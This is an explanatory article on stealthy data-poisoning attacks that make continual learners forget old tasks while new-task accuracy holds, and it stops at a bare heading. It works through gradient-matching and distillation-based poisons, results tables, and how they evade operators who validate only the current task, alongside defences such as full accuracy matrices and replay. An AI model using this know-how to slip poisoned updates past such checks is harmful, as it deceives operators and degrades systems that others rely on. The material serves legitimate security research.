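# Stealthy Forgetting Attacks: How Poisoned Continual Learners Lose Old Tasks While New-Task Accuracy Holds or Rises

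## Continual learning and the checks it usually gets

Continual learning means training a machine-learning model on one task after another, usually without full access to the data from earlier tasks. A model trained this way, called a continual learner, may lose much of its ability on an old task while it learns a new one. Researchers call such a large loss catastrophic forgetting, and much of the research on continual learning tries to prevent it. In a forgetting attack, someone who can influence the training data for a new task changes that data to make the model forget an older task. The attack is stealthy when accuracy on the new task holds or rises, because an operator who tests the updated model only on that task will find nothing wrong. Most demonstrations date from 2022 to 2024 and use small neural networks that classify images.

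### How networks forget

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are. If the network is then trained only on data from a second task, nothing keeps the parameters near the values that suited the first, so it can forget that task. This forgetting is called "catastrophic" because two studies, in 1989 and 1990, found that even a little training on new data caused drastic forgetting, much worse than anything seen in people (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had thought the harm might be mild, because many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks.

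Limited network capacity does not explain this, because the same network learns both tasks well when their examples are mixed together. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies tend to rely on that fact and periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, despite the computing expense. Continual learning is an attempt to avoid that expense.

Reducing forgetting involves a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep what the model has learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Measures that raise one often lower the other. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off in image classifiers. When the classifiers kept many more old examples than usual, they forgot less, but their accuracy on new tasks generally fell.

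### Methods that hold old tasks in place

Regularization methods add a penalty to the loss that grows as important parameters move. Most of them minimize something close to

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $I_i$ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it. Take λ = 1. Moving a parameter of importance 10 by half a unit adds 2.5 to the loss, while the same move in a parameter of importance 0.1 adds only 0.025. Training therefore does most of its new learning in parameters that the old tasks hardly use. The coefficient λ sets the balance: a larger value preserves more old knowledge and leaves less room for the new task, as Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, note.

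The best-known method of this family is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). EWC takes its importance values from the Fisher information, which near a solution indicates how sharply the old task's loss would rise if a parameter moved a little. They compare the penalty to springs that pull the parameters back towards the old solution, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter more. They expected this to work because a large network has many parameter settings that perform equally well, which makes it likely that some good solution for the new task lies near the old one.

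They tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to every parameter equally protected the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. EWC let it learn the second task while retaining the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title and again found far less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly worse learning of new tasks.

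Synaptic intelligence (SI), introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017), uses the same kind of squared penalty as EWC but calculates the importance values differently. During each task, SI tracks how much of the fall in loss came from each parameter's movement. It then divides that amount by the square of the distance the parameter moved (plus a small constant to avoid division by zero). EWC needs a separate calculation at the end of each task, whereas SI tracks these contributions during training.

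Neither method uses old examples while training on the new task. Zenke and colleagues assume that the losses on old tasks are unavailable, so they build a substitute from the path the parameters took. The penalty measures how far the parameters move, which is only a proxy for damage to old tasks. The proxy is decent near the old solution and gets worse further away.

Replay is a more direct method that mixes examples of old tasks into the training on the new one. In the simplest version, the operator stores some real examples and adds the loss on them to the loss on the new data. A small store can be enough, because keeping a skill usually takes less training than acquiring it. Common benchmarks allow 20 stored examples per class, which Cho and colleagues put at roughly 4% of the training data.

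Generative replay does without the store. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, pair the network that solves the tasks, the solver, with a generator, a second network that produces synthetic inputs resembling old ones. When a new task arrives, the generator supplies old-looking inputs, the previous solver labels them, and a new solver trains on the mixture:

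$$L = r\,L_{\text{new}} + (1-r)\,L_{\text{synthetic}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of weight on real new data. A new generator trains on the same mixture of inputs, so that it can produce inputs like those from all tasks so far when the solver learns the next one. On permuted MNIST, this kept accuracy on old tasks high throughout the sequence, while replaying random noise with the old solver's answers did not help. The method therefore depends on a good generator, which is hard to train on complicated images.

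How much a learner forgets without an attacker also depends on how it is tested. In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task an input belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same but the kind of input changes, as when a system learns to drive in sunshine and later in snow. In class-incremental learning, the model must distinguish a growing number of classes, including classes that never appeared together in training. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) compares the same methods under all three conditions on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over the five tasks.

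| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| Stored replay, 100 examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| All tasks trained together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

On clean data, EWC and SI look excellent in the left column but are nearly useless in the right one. A poor score on an old task is therefore weak evidence of an attack by itself. It should be compared with a clean reference run, which repeats the same update on trusted data and shows how much forgetting is normal for that method and kind of test.

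### Attackers who change the training data

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two nested optimization problems. In the inner problem, the victim trains as usual, lowering the loss on whatever data arrive. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the alterations so that this training produces parameters that do the desired harm. An attacker has many chances to poison a continual learner, since every new task brings a new batch of data, often from sources the operator does not control. Liu and Ditzler cite a finding that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for less than 60 dollars.

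The crude way to make a model forget is to add old-task examples with wrong labels to the new data, but anyone who looks through the data may spot them. Clean-label poisoning changes the inputs slightly and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels turns up no errors. Researchers usually limit the change with a perturbation bound, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single input value may change. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 lets each pixel change by at most a tenth of the full range. A smaller ε makes the poison harder to see but also makes it harder to cause forgetting, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its ε.

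A backdoor is a learned error that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like a normal one, so ordinary tests of every task, old and new, can miss the backdoor. Plain forgetting is easier to catch because it shows up on unmarked examples of the targeted task (the old task that the attacker wants the model to lose), as long as someone tests the model on them.

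Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Liu and Ditzler's white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the data for both the new task and the targeted task. Their gray-box attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters, and their black-box attacker knows neither. Both the gray-box and black-box attackers train a substitute model on a separate sample of the targeted task's data. In the threat model of Abbasi and colleagues, the attacker can read the victim's parameters but has no old data and does not know which continual-learning method the victim uses. The white-, gray- and black-box labels don't establish which of these attackers is stronger, because that depends on whether parameters or old data are easier to steal.

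At one extreme, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows the current state of the model and its dataset. At the other, *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker only the current task's data. Standard image corruptions still did serious harm, but they harmed plasticity as well as stability, so an operator who watches new-task accuracy might notice.

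To stay hidden, an attacker has to plan for the operator's checks. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish a "reckless" attacker, who assumes that nobody evaluates the updated model, from a "cautious" one, who assumes that the operator monitors accuracy on the latest task and so tries to preserve it. The cautious attack is harder, and how useful it is depends on how many operators monitor only the latest task.

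### The accuracy matrix

A standard way to track what a continual learner knows is to test it on every task each time it finishes learning one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, assume a test set for each task and record the results in an accuracy matrix $R$, where $R(i,j)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training through task $i$. Column $j$ shows how accuracy on task $j$ changes as the model learns other tasks.

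Backward transfer (BWT) condenses the matrix into one number. After $T$ tasks,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,j) - R(j,j)\big)$$

Each term is an old task's current accuracy minus its accuracy just after the model learned it. Negative values mean forgetting, while positive values mean later training improved accuracy on older tasks, which occasionally happens when tasks are related.

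Suppose a model scores 0.95 on task 1 and 0.93 on task 2 when it first learns them. It then learns task 3, once from clean data and once from poisoned data.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When first learned | 0.95 | 0.93 | | |
| After task 3, clean run | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| After task 3, poisoned run | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.215 |

The two differences are −0.07 and −0.03 for the clean run (mean −0.05) and −0.40 and −0.03 for the poisoned run (mean −0.215). The clean run also lost 7 points on task 1, so the attack accounts for 33 of the 40 points the poisoned run lost there. An operator with the full table would reject the poisoned model, but one who sees only the task 3 column would prefer it, because it scores 0.94 there and the clean model scores 0.93.

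Averages can also obscure an attack on a single task, which is easiest to see in that task's own column. If the example had twenty old tasks, with the same results for task 1 and a loss of 0.03 on each of the other nineteen in both runs, BWT would be −0.032 for the clean run and about −0.049 for the poisoned one. The gap between the runs would shrink from 0.165 to less than 0.02, though the damage to task 1 would be the same. Average accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model with 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as a model with those scores reversed, though the former forgot everything and the latter learned nothing new.

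Researchers still fill in the whole matrix. The experiments in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) use streams of 100 tasks and score every task seen so far after each update, for a total of 5,050 entries per stream. They measure forgetting from each task's best score rather than its first, a sensible change if a task's score can rise before it falls.

### Which entries an operator sees

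Current-task validation tests an updated model only on data from the task it has just learned, so each update fills one cell of the matrix. Over time, an operator who runs only this check collects the diagonal entries $R(1,1)$, $R(2,2)$, $R(3,3)$ and so on, which are the "before" values in the BWT formula. The operator never measures the "after" values, which are below the diagonal.

The cells on the diagonal are also weak checks because a new task has no earlier score to compare with. Before the model trains on task 3, its accuracy on that task is at or near chance. If it scores 0.94 after the update, the operator can compare that only with a general idea of what such a model should achieve. A score of 0.40 would raise an alarm, but the difference between 0.93 and 0.94 would be too small to mean anything to the operator, who would normally have no second run to reveal it anyway. Each old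 task does have an earlier score, from the day the model learned it. Comparing the current score with that one would expose the attack, but the operator does not check the old tasks.

Continual learners usually aren't checked on old tasks because the old data are gone. The literature gives two main reasons for this, privacy and storage, and Shin and colleagues offer both as motives for generative replay. Storage is the weaker reason. Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward*, cite a calculation that storing ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs 500 dollars, enough for 63 years of storage. A test set is a fraction of the size of a training set, so cost is an even weaker reason not to keep some old data for checking.

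Privacy is a better reason to discard old data, but it too is weaker than sometimes supposed. Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, observe that benchmarks that let the learner keep even a few old examples already break the rule against keeping data that supposedly motivates them. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) points out that deleting the data does not guarantee privacy either, because networks tend to memorize what they train on. Still, where the law or a contract requires deletion, the operator would normally have to delete any copy set aside for testing too.

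In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) design an attack on one chosen old task, starting from a much stronger premise. They write that in real-world use it is "impossible to verify" whether a model still works well on past tasks, because memory and privacy problems have made the old data unavailable. The operator can then check only the model's accuracy on the new task's training data.

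This is not true of continual learners in general. EWC and SI train without old data, but the finished model can still be run on old examples. In the paper that introduced EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn and regularly tested it on all ten, without letting it train on the tests. Han and colleagues report accuracy on every old task after their attack, which required test data for each of those tasks. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) describes learning without any stored data as desirable, but not as part of what makes a learner continual.

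Recent work outside the small-image setting routinely keeps old data for checking. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which studies continued training of language models, measures forgetting on general text held out of training. The system in *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) keeps 80 check examples for every earlier task.

Some operators may lack the old data they would need to test for forgetting. A firm that updates a model it obtained from somebody else may never have had that data. A home robot that learns the layout of a flat collects images that its owner would not want sent elsewhere, and Verwimp and colleagues recall a 2022 case in which a robot vacuum cleaner sent sensitive pictures back to the manufacturer for labelling. The manufacturer can still keep a test set for the abilities it trained before sale, such as recognizing objects and avoiding collisions, and run it after each update.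 But it has no such set for the rooms the robot learned at home, so if an attacker made the robot forget one of them, its memory of that room would go untested until it next went in.

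## How altered new-task data can undo an old task

In a forgetting attack, the ordinary training procedure causes the forgetting, because it adjusts the parameters to fit whatever new data it is given. A single training step shows how an old task can get worse while the new one improves.

### The effect of one step

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves each parameter the opposite way, by its entry in the gradient times a small step size η (eta). With some poison in the new data, the step is

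$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,(g_{\text{new}} + g_{\text{poison}})$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ comes from the clean examples and $g_{\text{poison}}$ from the altered ones. For a small step, the loss on an old task changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot(g_{\text{new}} + g_{\text{poison}})$$

The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The step also helps the old task if the dot product is positive, and harms it if the dot product is negative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use this sign to spot harm to old tasks during training. They note that the sign is reliable only if the loss is close to a straight line over the length of the step.

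For example, a model might have two parameters and a step size of 0.1. The old-task gradient is (1, 0), the clean new-task gradient is (0, 1), and the poison gradient is (−1, 0.2).

| | Total gradient followed | Change in old-task loss | Change in new-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean step | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.10 |
| Poisoned step | (−1, 1.2) | +0.10 | −0.12 |

The new task does not depend on the first parameter, so the clean data does not counteract the poison's effect on it. The poison happens to move the second parameter in the same direction as the clean data does, so the new-task loss falls by 0.12 instead of 0.10.

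In general, the attacker wants a poison gradient that opposes the old-task gradient without opposing the new-task one. Such a direction exists unless the old-task gradient is zero or the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, which is very unlikely with thousands of parameters. Producing that gradient from a few plausible examples is harder. The poison gradient in the table is slightly longer than the clean one, so if poison made up 5% of the data, each poisoned example would have to contribute about 19 times as much as each clean one.

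### Imitating mislabelled examples

Old-task examples with wrong labels can push hard against what the model has learned. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the size of the push on each class's score is the gap between the probability the model gives that class and its target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for any other. Suppose there are two classes, and a model trained on the old task gives the right one a probability of 0.99. A correct label then pushes each score by only 0.01, while a wrong label pushes each by 0.99 in the opposite direction. A wrong label therefore pushes harder the better the model knows the old task.

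Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, started from this crude attack and looked for a way to hide it. Their attacker may not add old-task examples or change any labels, but may slightly alter some of the new task's inputs. The aim is to make the altered inputs produce nearly the same gradient as the mislabelled old examples would have:

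$$\min_{X'}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(X',\,Y_{\text{new}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{old}},\,Y_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

Here $X'$ denotes the altered new-task inputs, which stay within the perturbation bound ε of the originals and keep their correct labels $Y_{\text{new}}$. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two gradients. If the gradients matched perfectly, the training step would be the same as if the data included the mislabelled old examples, even though it contains none. In this version the attacker needs the model's current parameters and examples of the old task to compute the gradient to be imitated.

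*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) had already used gradient matching to make newly trained networks misclassify one chosen image. It worked on ImageNet, which is much harder than any dataset in the forgetting experiments, but making a model misclassify one image is a smaller job than making it forget a whole task.

Altered new-task examples also have a weaker effect than the mislabelled old examples they imitate, partly because ε limits the alteration. The model has to get the old task wrong to fit a mislabelled old example, but it can fit an altered new-task example by learning the new task correctly, after which that example's gradient shrinks.

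### Does the new task look better?

Li and Ditzler write that the gradient from the mislabelled examples leaves the model with poor performance on the old task and "seemingly higher performance on the new tasks". Their results can be used to check this claim. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on two benchmarks. MNIST Fellowship has three tasks, which cover digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Rotated MNIST has five tasks, each showing the same ten digits at a different angle. The attacker targeted Task 1 by poisoning every later task with an ε of 0.1.

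The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, when poison made up 10% of the later tasks' data. "Altered" means new-task images with correct labels, and "mislabelled" means old-task images with wrong ones.

| Benchmark and method | Task 1: clean | Task 1: altered | Task 1: mislabelled | Newest task: clean | Newest task: altered | Newest task: mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
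| Fellowship, EWC | 66.73 | 56.34 | 4.79 | 82.11 | 82.89 | 82.22 |
| Fellowship, online EWC | 69.43 | 59.24 | 2.57 | 81.16 | 82.23 | 81.56 |
| Fellowship, SI | 65.97 | 60.76 | 3.79 | 76.84 | 77.75 | 75.37 |
| Rotated, EWC | 73.20 | 68.07 | 34.00 | 90.35 | 90.34 | 88.00 |
| Rotated, online EWC | 67.50 | 59.10 | 24.98 | 90.09 | 90.35 | 87.27 |
| Rotated, SI | 59.02 | 48.94 | 27.03 | 88.07 | 89.12 | 86.80 |

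The remark is about mislabelled examples, and the results for those mostly contradict it. Accuracy on the newest task fell by up to 2.8 points in four of the six cases and rose by less than half a point in the other two.

The remark fits the altered examples better. Li and Ditzler also tested them at 5, 15 and 20% of the data. On Fellowship, accuracy on the newest task was 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than in the clean run at every percentage, and some of these gains are larger than the reported uncertainty. (This excludes the 20% results for EWC and online EWC, which are identical to the last digit and probably a copying error.) On Rotated MNIST, seven of the twelve results were higher than the clean run, one was equal and four were lower. The altered examples therefore seem to have left accuracy on the newest task about the same, with a small gain on one benchmark.

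A 10% dose is already enough to cause forgetting that validation on the current task would miss. Task 1 lost between 5 and 10 points in all six cases, while accuracy on the newest task never fell by more than 0.01.

The attack sometimes also damaged tasks it did not target. With SI on Rotated MNIST, 20% poison lowered accuracy by about 14 points on task 1 and about 8 on task 2, perhaps because the network uses much of what it has learned for both sets of rotated digits. An operator who tested any of the early tasks could have noticed a drop.

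### The successor study

Liu and Ditzler extended the idea in PACOL (2023). They describe the 2022 paper as their own earlier work, although the first author's surname is spelled Li there. PACOL keeps the same objective but is designed to make the altered examples match the gradient from mislabelled data at several points in training, since a match at one setting of the parameters may not hold after the next few steps.

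The experiments again targeted task 1, but the poison appeared only in tasks 4 and 5, where it made up 1, 3 or 5% of the training data. The study added generative replay and two datasets with harder images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Their "Split" versions have two classes per task, like Split MNIST. The next table gives accuracy in percent after all five tasks, when the white-box attacker made the altered examples. Figures for the penalty methods are averages of ten runs. Poison is 5% of the data unless marked otherwise.

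| Benchmark and method | Task 1: clean | Task 1: altered | Task 1: mislabelled | Task 5: clean | Task 5: altered | Task 5: mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST, EWC | 63.2 | 55.7 | 33.0 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 60.3 |
| Rotation MNIST, online EWC | 64.8 | 52.3 | 32.4 | 61.9 | 59.8 | 55.2 |
| Rotation MNIST, SI | 54.5 | 42.4 | 21.4 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| Split MNIST, generative replay | 87.1 | 65.7 | 4.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
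| Split SVHN, generative replay | 71.0 | 59.8 | 14.7 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Split CIFAR-10, generative replay | 78.3 | 75.6 | 71.9 (at 3%) | 89.4 | 87.7 | 88.6 (at 3%) |

The attack worked most clearly on Split MNIST, where task 1 lost 21 points of accuracy and task 5 lost 0.1, too little for an operator to notice. Most of the damage appeared at the lowest dose, as 1% poison cut task 1 accuracy to 71.9%. The attack also worked against SI on Rotation MNIST, where task 1 lost 12 points and task 5 rose slightly. At 1% poison, though, SI lost less than 2 points on task 1, which is within the uncertainty of the runs. EWC and online EWC both lost about 2 points on task 5, which may also be noise.

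The attack barely worked on Split CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on task 1 by only 2.7 points, and it also lowered accuracy on task 5, which an operator would check, by 1.7 points. Even mislabelled examples, at the 3% dose, lowered task 1 accuracy by only 6.4 points. These were the hardest images in the study, so the result gives some reason to doubt that the large losses on digits would carry over to more realistic data. But this is only one benchmark, and the experiments don't show why the losses were so small.

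Mislabelling did far more damage than alteration in all the other rows. On Split MNIST it left task 1 accuracy at 4.3%, well below chance whether the model is choosing between two digits or all ten. A model that had only forgotten the task would score near chance, so this one had learned wrong answers. Altering examples is a weaker version of the same attack, but the altered examples are harder to detect. In a test on digits, filters that removed nearly all the mislabelled examples missed most of the altered ones.

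The attacker doesn't always need the model's parameters. Liu and Ditzler say that white-box attacks did the most damage, but on Split MNIST the black-box attacker, using a substitute model, lowered task 1 accuracy to 63.7%, slightly below the white-box result. With SI on Rotation MNIST, the black-box attacker lowered it to 47.0%. Pawlak and colleagues therefore understate the threat when they list PACOL among the attacks that require access to the trained model.

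### Where the one-step picture breaks down

The one-step formula makes the awkward prediction that no step does any harm, whatever the poison, once the model has finished learning the old task. The model is then near a minimum of the old loss, where the gradient is about zero. The old-task gradient of (1, 0) in the worked example comes from a model that had not finished learning that task.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) deals with this case by adding the next term of the approximation. With the gradient gone, the change in old-task loss is about

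$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total movement of the parameters and $H$, the Hessian, records how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. The damage now depends on how far the parameters travel and how steep the valley is along the way.

Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 20 in the first parameter and none in the second. The clean step moves only the second parameter, so the old loss doesn't change. The poisoned step moves the first parameter by 0.1, which raises the old loss by ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.10. A second identical step adds 0.30, three times as much as the first, for a total increase of 0.40. After the first poisoned step, the model is no longer at the minimum, so the old gradient is nonzero and the one-step formula no longer gives zero for another such step.

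The mislabelled gradient is a good one for the attacker to imitate because it consists of parameter changes that alter the model's answers on old-task inputs. Near a good solution, the old-task loss curves in those directions. At a minimum of that loss, moving either way along them does harm.

Evidence from forgetting without poisoning mostly supports the curvature-based account. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies a similar approximation to models fine-tuned on one task after another, and reports that tasks ending in flatter minima are forgotten less. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) separates the damage due to curvature from the damage due to the old task's remaining gradient. In one image-classifying network that forgot quickly, curvature accounted for 77% of the damage. But a warning signal based on curvature at the starting point predicted forgetting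 poorly in that network, possibly because the curvature changed quickly as the parameters moved. An attacker who relied on curvature at the starting point would have the same trouble predicting forgetting.

*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) argues that the first gradient update on a new task, corrected for curvature, can already explain forgetting. The attack papers also rely on a simplified analysis carrying over to actual training. Li and Ditzler derive their attack for plain gradient descent with no data-dependent penalty, then test it on learners that have penalties and use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. The derivation motivates the attack, but the evidence that it works comes from the accuracy tables.

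### Why a penalty does not cancel the push

EWC and SI are meant to stop important parameters from moving, but their squared penalty can't fully block the attack because it exerts no force until a parameter has moved. The force then grows with distance, so a parameter under steady pressure from the poison settles where the two balance, some way from its old value.

In the example, suppose the poison pushes the first parameter with a constant force of 1. If the penalty's strength times the parameter's importance (λ times $I$) is 5, the parameter stops after moving 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1, and the old loss rises by 0.10. If the product is 1, the parameter moves 0.5 and the old loss rises by 2.5. These figures tend to overstate the damage, because the real push from altered examples weakens as the model fits them. Doubling λ would halve the distance, but also double the resistance to any change the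 new task legitimately needs in that parameter.

The penalty can't distinguish poisoned data from a real change of task. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proves a version of this for a broad family of penalty methods. If the attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of all tasks, there are problems on which no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges to the right solution, because the poison is statistically similar to a real change of task. This is a worst-case result about long sequences, so it doesn't predict how much a learner with five tasks will lose. It suggests that better tuning of λ won't solve the problem in general.

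Penalties do help in some cases. Li and Ditzler found EWC more robust than online EWC and SI on Rotated MNIST, where with 20% poison EWC lost 6 points on task 1, online EWC lost 10 and SI lost 14. They suspect that EWC benefits from keeping separate importance values for each task. However, EWC had no such advantage on Fellowship.

Stronger regularization can increase the measured damage to past tasks. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the regularization strength from 1 to 10 in their attack experiments, the accuracy drop on past tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1, while the drop on future tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. One likely reason is that a learner that retains more in the clean run has more accuracy to lose under attack.

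### Why replay can fail, and when it works

Replay should do better because it measures the old loss instead of estimating it from distances. Suppose training on task 5 weights the new data by 0.2 and the old examples by 0.8, a common choice in generative replay. If the old examples were faithful, the same push of 1 would move the first parameter by only 0.0125 and raise the old loss by less than 0.002. A drop of 21 points on Split MNIST suggests that the replayed examples were not faithful.

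Generative replay can reinforce its own mistakes. By task 5, the solver that labels the synthetic inputs has already trained on the poisoned data in task 4, so any mistakes it has picked up on task 1 become labels for the next round of training. The generator has also learned from poisoned images. Liu and Ditzler do not test this explanation, but it fits how the method works.

Their conclusion that generative replay is more vulnerable than the penalty methods holds for mislabelled examples, but their clean-label results don't support it. On Rotation MNIST, the only benchmark where they tried both, 5% white-box poison lowered generative replay's task 1 accuracy by about 10 points, within the 7 to 12 points that the penalty methods lost. That comparison is rough because the networks and the perturbation bounds differed.

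However, when Pawlak and colleagues gave their learners a buffer of 2,000 real, clean images, their attack stopped hurting the old tasks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks rose from 84.5% to 93% under one version of the attack, though the model learned almost nothing usable about the poisoned task. The attack used ordinary image corruptions such as blur, so a poison designed to imitate old-task gradients might work better against the buffer.

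The protection also depends on the stored examples staying clean. Pawlak and colleagues call a guarantee of clean storage unrealistic, since theirs holds only because their attacker poisons a single task. In experiments in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a method that stores examples held up better than EWC when the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, but did significantly worse than the penalty methods when attacks were frequent.

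An operator with clean examples could also use them to block harmful steps directly. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, if a proposed step conflicts with the gradient of a stored old task, the learner replaces it with the nearest step that does not. In the curved example, this method would not block the first poisoned step, because the old gradient starts at zero. From the second step on, it would turn the total gradient of (−1, 1.2) into (0, 1.2). The old loss would stop rising at 0.10, and the new task would keep all of its improvement. Neither gradient-imitation paper tested its attack against this method.

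## Attacks that preserve the accuracies an operator watches

The gradient-imitation attacks aimed only to damage the targeted task, and they sometimes harmed old tasks that the attacker had not chosen. An attacker who expects checks can design the poison to damage some accuracies while preserving others. Two studies do this. Han and colleagues protect the old tasks they are not targeting. Abbasi and colleagues attack all the old tasks at once and, in the cautious version of their attack, protect the new one.

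### Damaging one old task and sparing the rest

Han and colleagues attack only one task because people might stop trusting a model that failed at everything it had learned before. Damage to a single task is also harder to notice when an operator tests only a few old tasks or looks only at average accuracy.

Their attacker slightly alters the new task's images, leaves the labels correct, and chooses the alterations to maximize

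$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{target}}(\theta) - \sum_{k} D_k(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the victim's parameters after training on the altered images, and $L_{\text{target}}$ is the victim's loss on the targeted task. $D_k$ measures how far the update has moved the victim's output probabilities on another old task $k$, and the sum covers every old task except the target. This sum is a distillation term. Distillation usually means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, and here the model to reproduce is the victim before the attack. If the victim's probability for the right answer on one of these other tasks falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the attacker's score hardly changes, but a fall to 0.30 lowers it a lot.

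This objective does not include the new task. The attacker relies on the victim to learn it through ordinary training, which should work because the images are correctly labelled.

In the main experiment, the victim learned five permuted MNIST tasks, and the attacker altered the images of the fifth with an ε of 0.2. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Method and task 5 data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
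|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, clean | 80.59 | 88.17 | 93.06 | 95.58 | 95.20 |
| EWC, clean | 90.29 | 94.93 | 95.70 | 96.23 | 97.00 |
| EWC, random noise | 86.57 | 93.56 | 92.73 | 96.87 | 96.17 |
| EWC, attack on task 1 | 60.05 | 93.44 | 93.60 | 96.66 | 96.20 |
| EWC, attack on task 2 | 90.54 | 56.25 | 94.86 | 96.39 | 96.19 |
| SI, clean | 91.02 | 96.05 | 95.29 | 96.58 | 97.17 |
| SI, random noise | 91.52 | 95.61 | 93.24 | 95.89 | 96.46 |
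| SI, attack on task 1 | 51.90 | 93.64 | 93.86 | 95.92 | 95.89 |
| SI, attack on task 2 | 85.84 | 56.18 | 90.13 | 91.83 | 96.20 |

With EWC, the attack on task 1 cut accuracy on that task from 90.3% to 60.1%, while accuracy on task 5, the new task, fell only from 97.0% to 96.2%. Random noise also lowered task 5 to 96.2%, so aiming the noise at an old task did not reduce new-task accuracy any further. The attack did more than cancel EWC's protection, since an unprotected network kept 80.6% on task 1.

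The distillation term accounts for most of the attack's precision in limiting damage to the target task. Han and colleagues repeated the attack on task 1 without the term and measured BWT on tasks 2, 3 and 4. With EWC, BWT was −1.29 points on clean data, −7.17 under the attack without the term and −1.95 with it. With SI, it was −0.87, −6.00 and −2.37. The term removed almost nine-tenths of the extra damage to the other old tasks in EWC and about seven-tenths in SI. Han and colleagues do not report how far task 1 fell without the term, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage to the target the attacker gave up by including it.

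The attack preserved accuracy on the other tasks less well when it targeted task 2 in a network trained with SI. Tasks 1, 3 and 4 each lost about 5 points, and an operator who tested any of them might have noticed.

### Weaker results on Split MNIST

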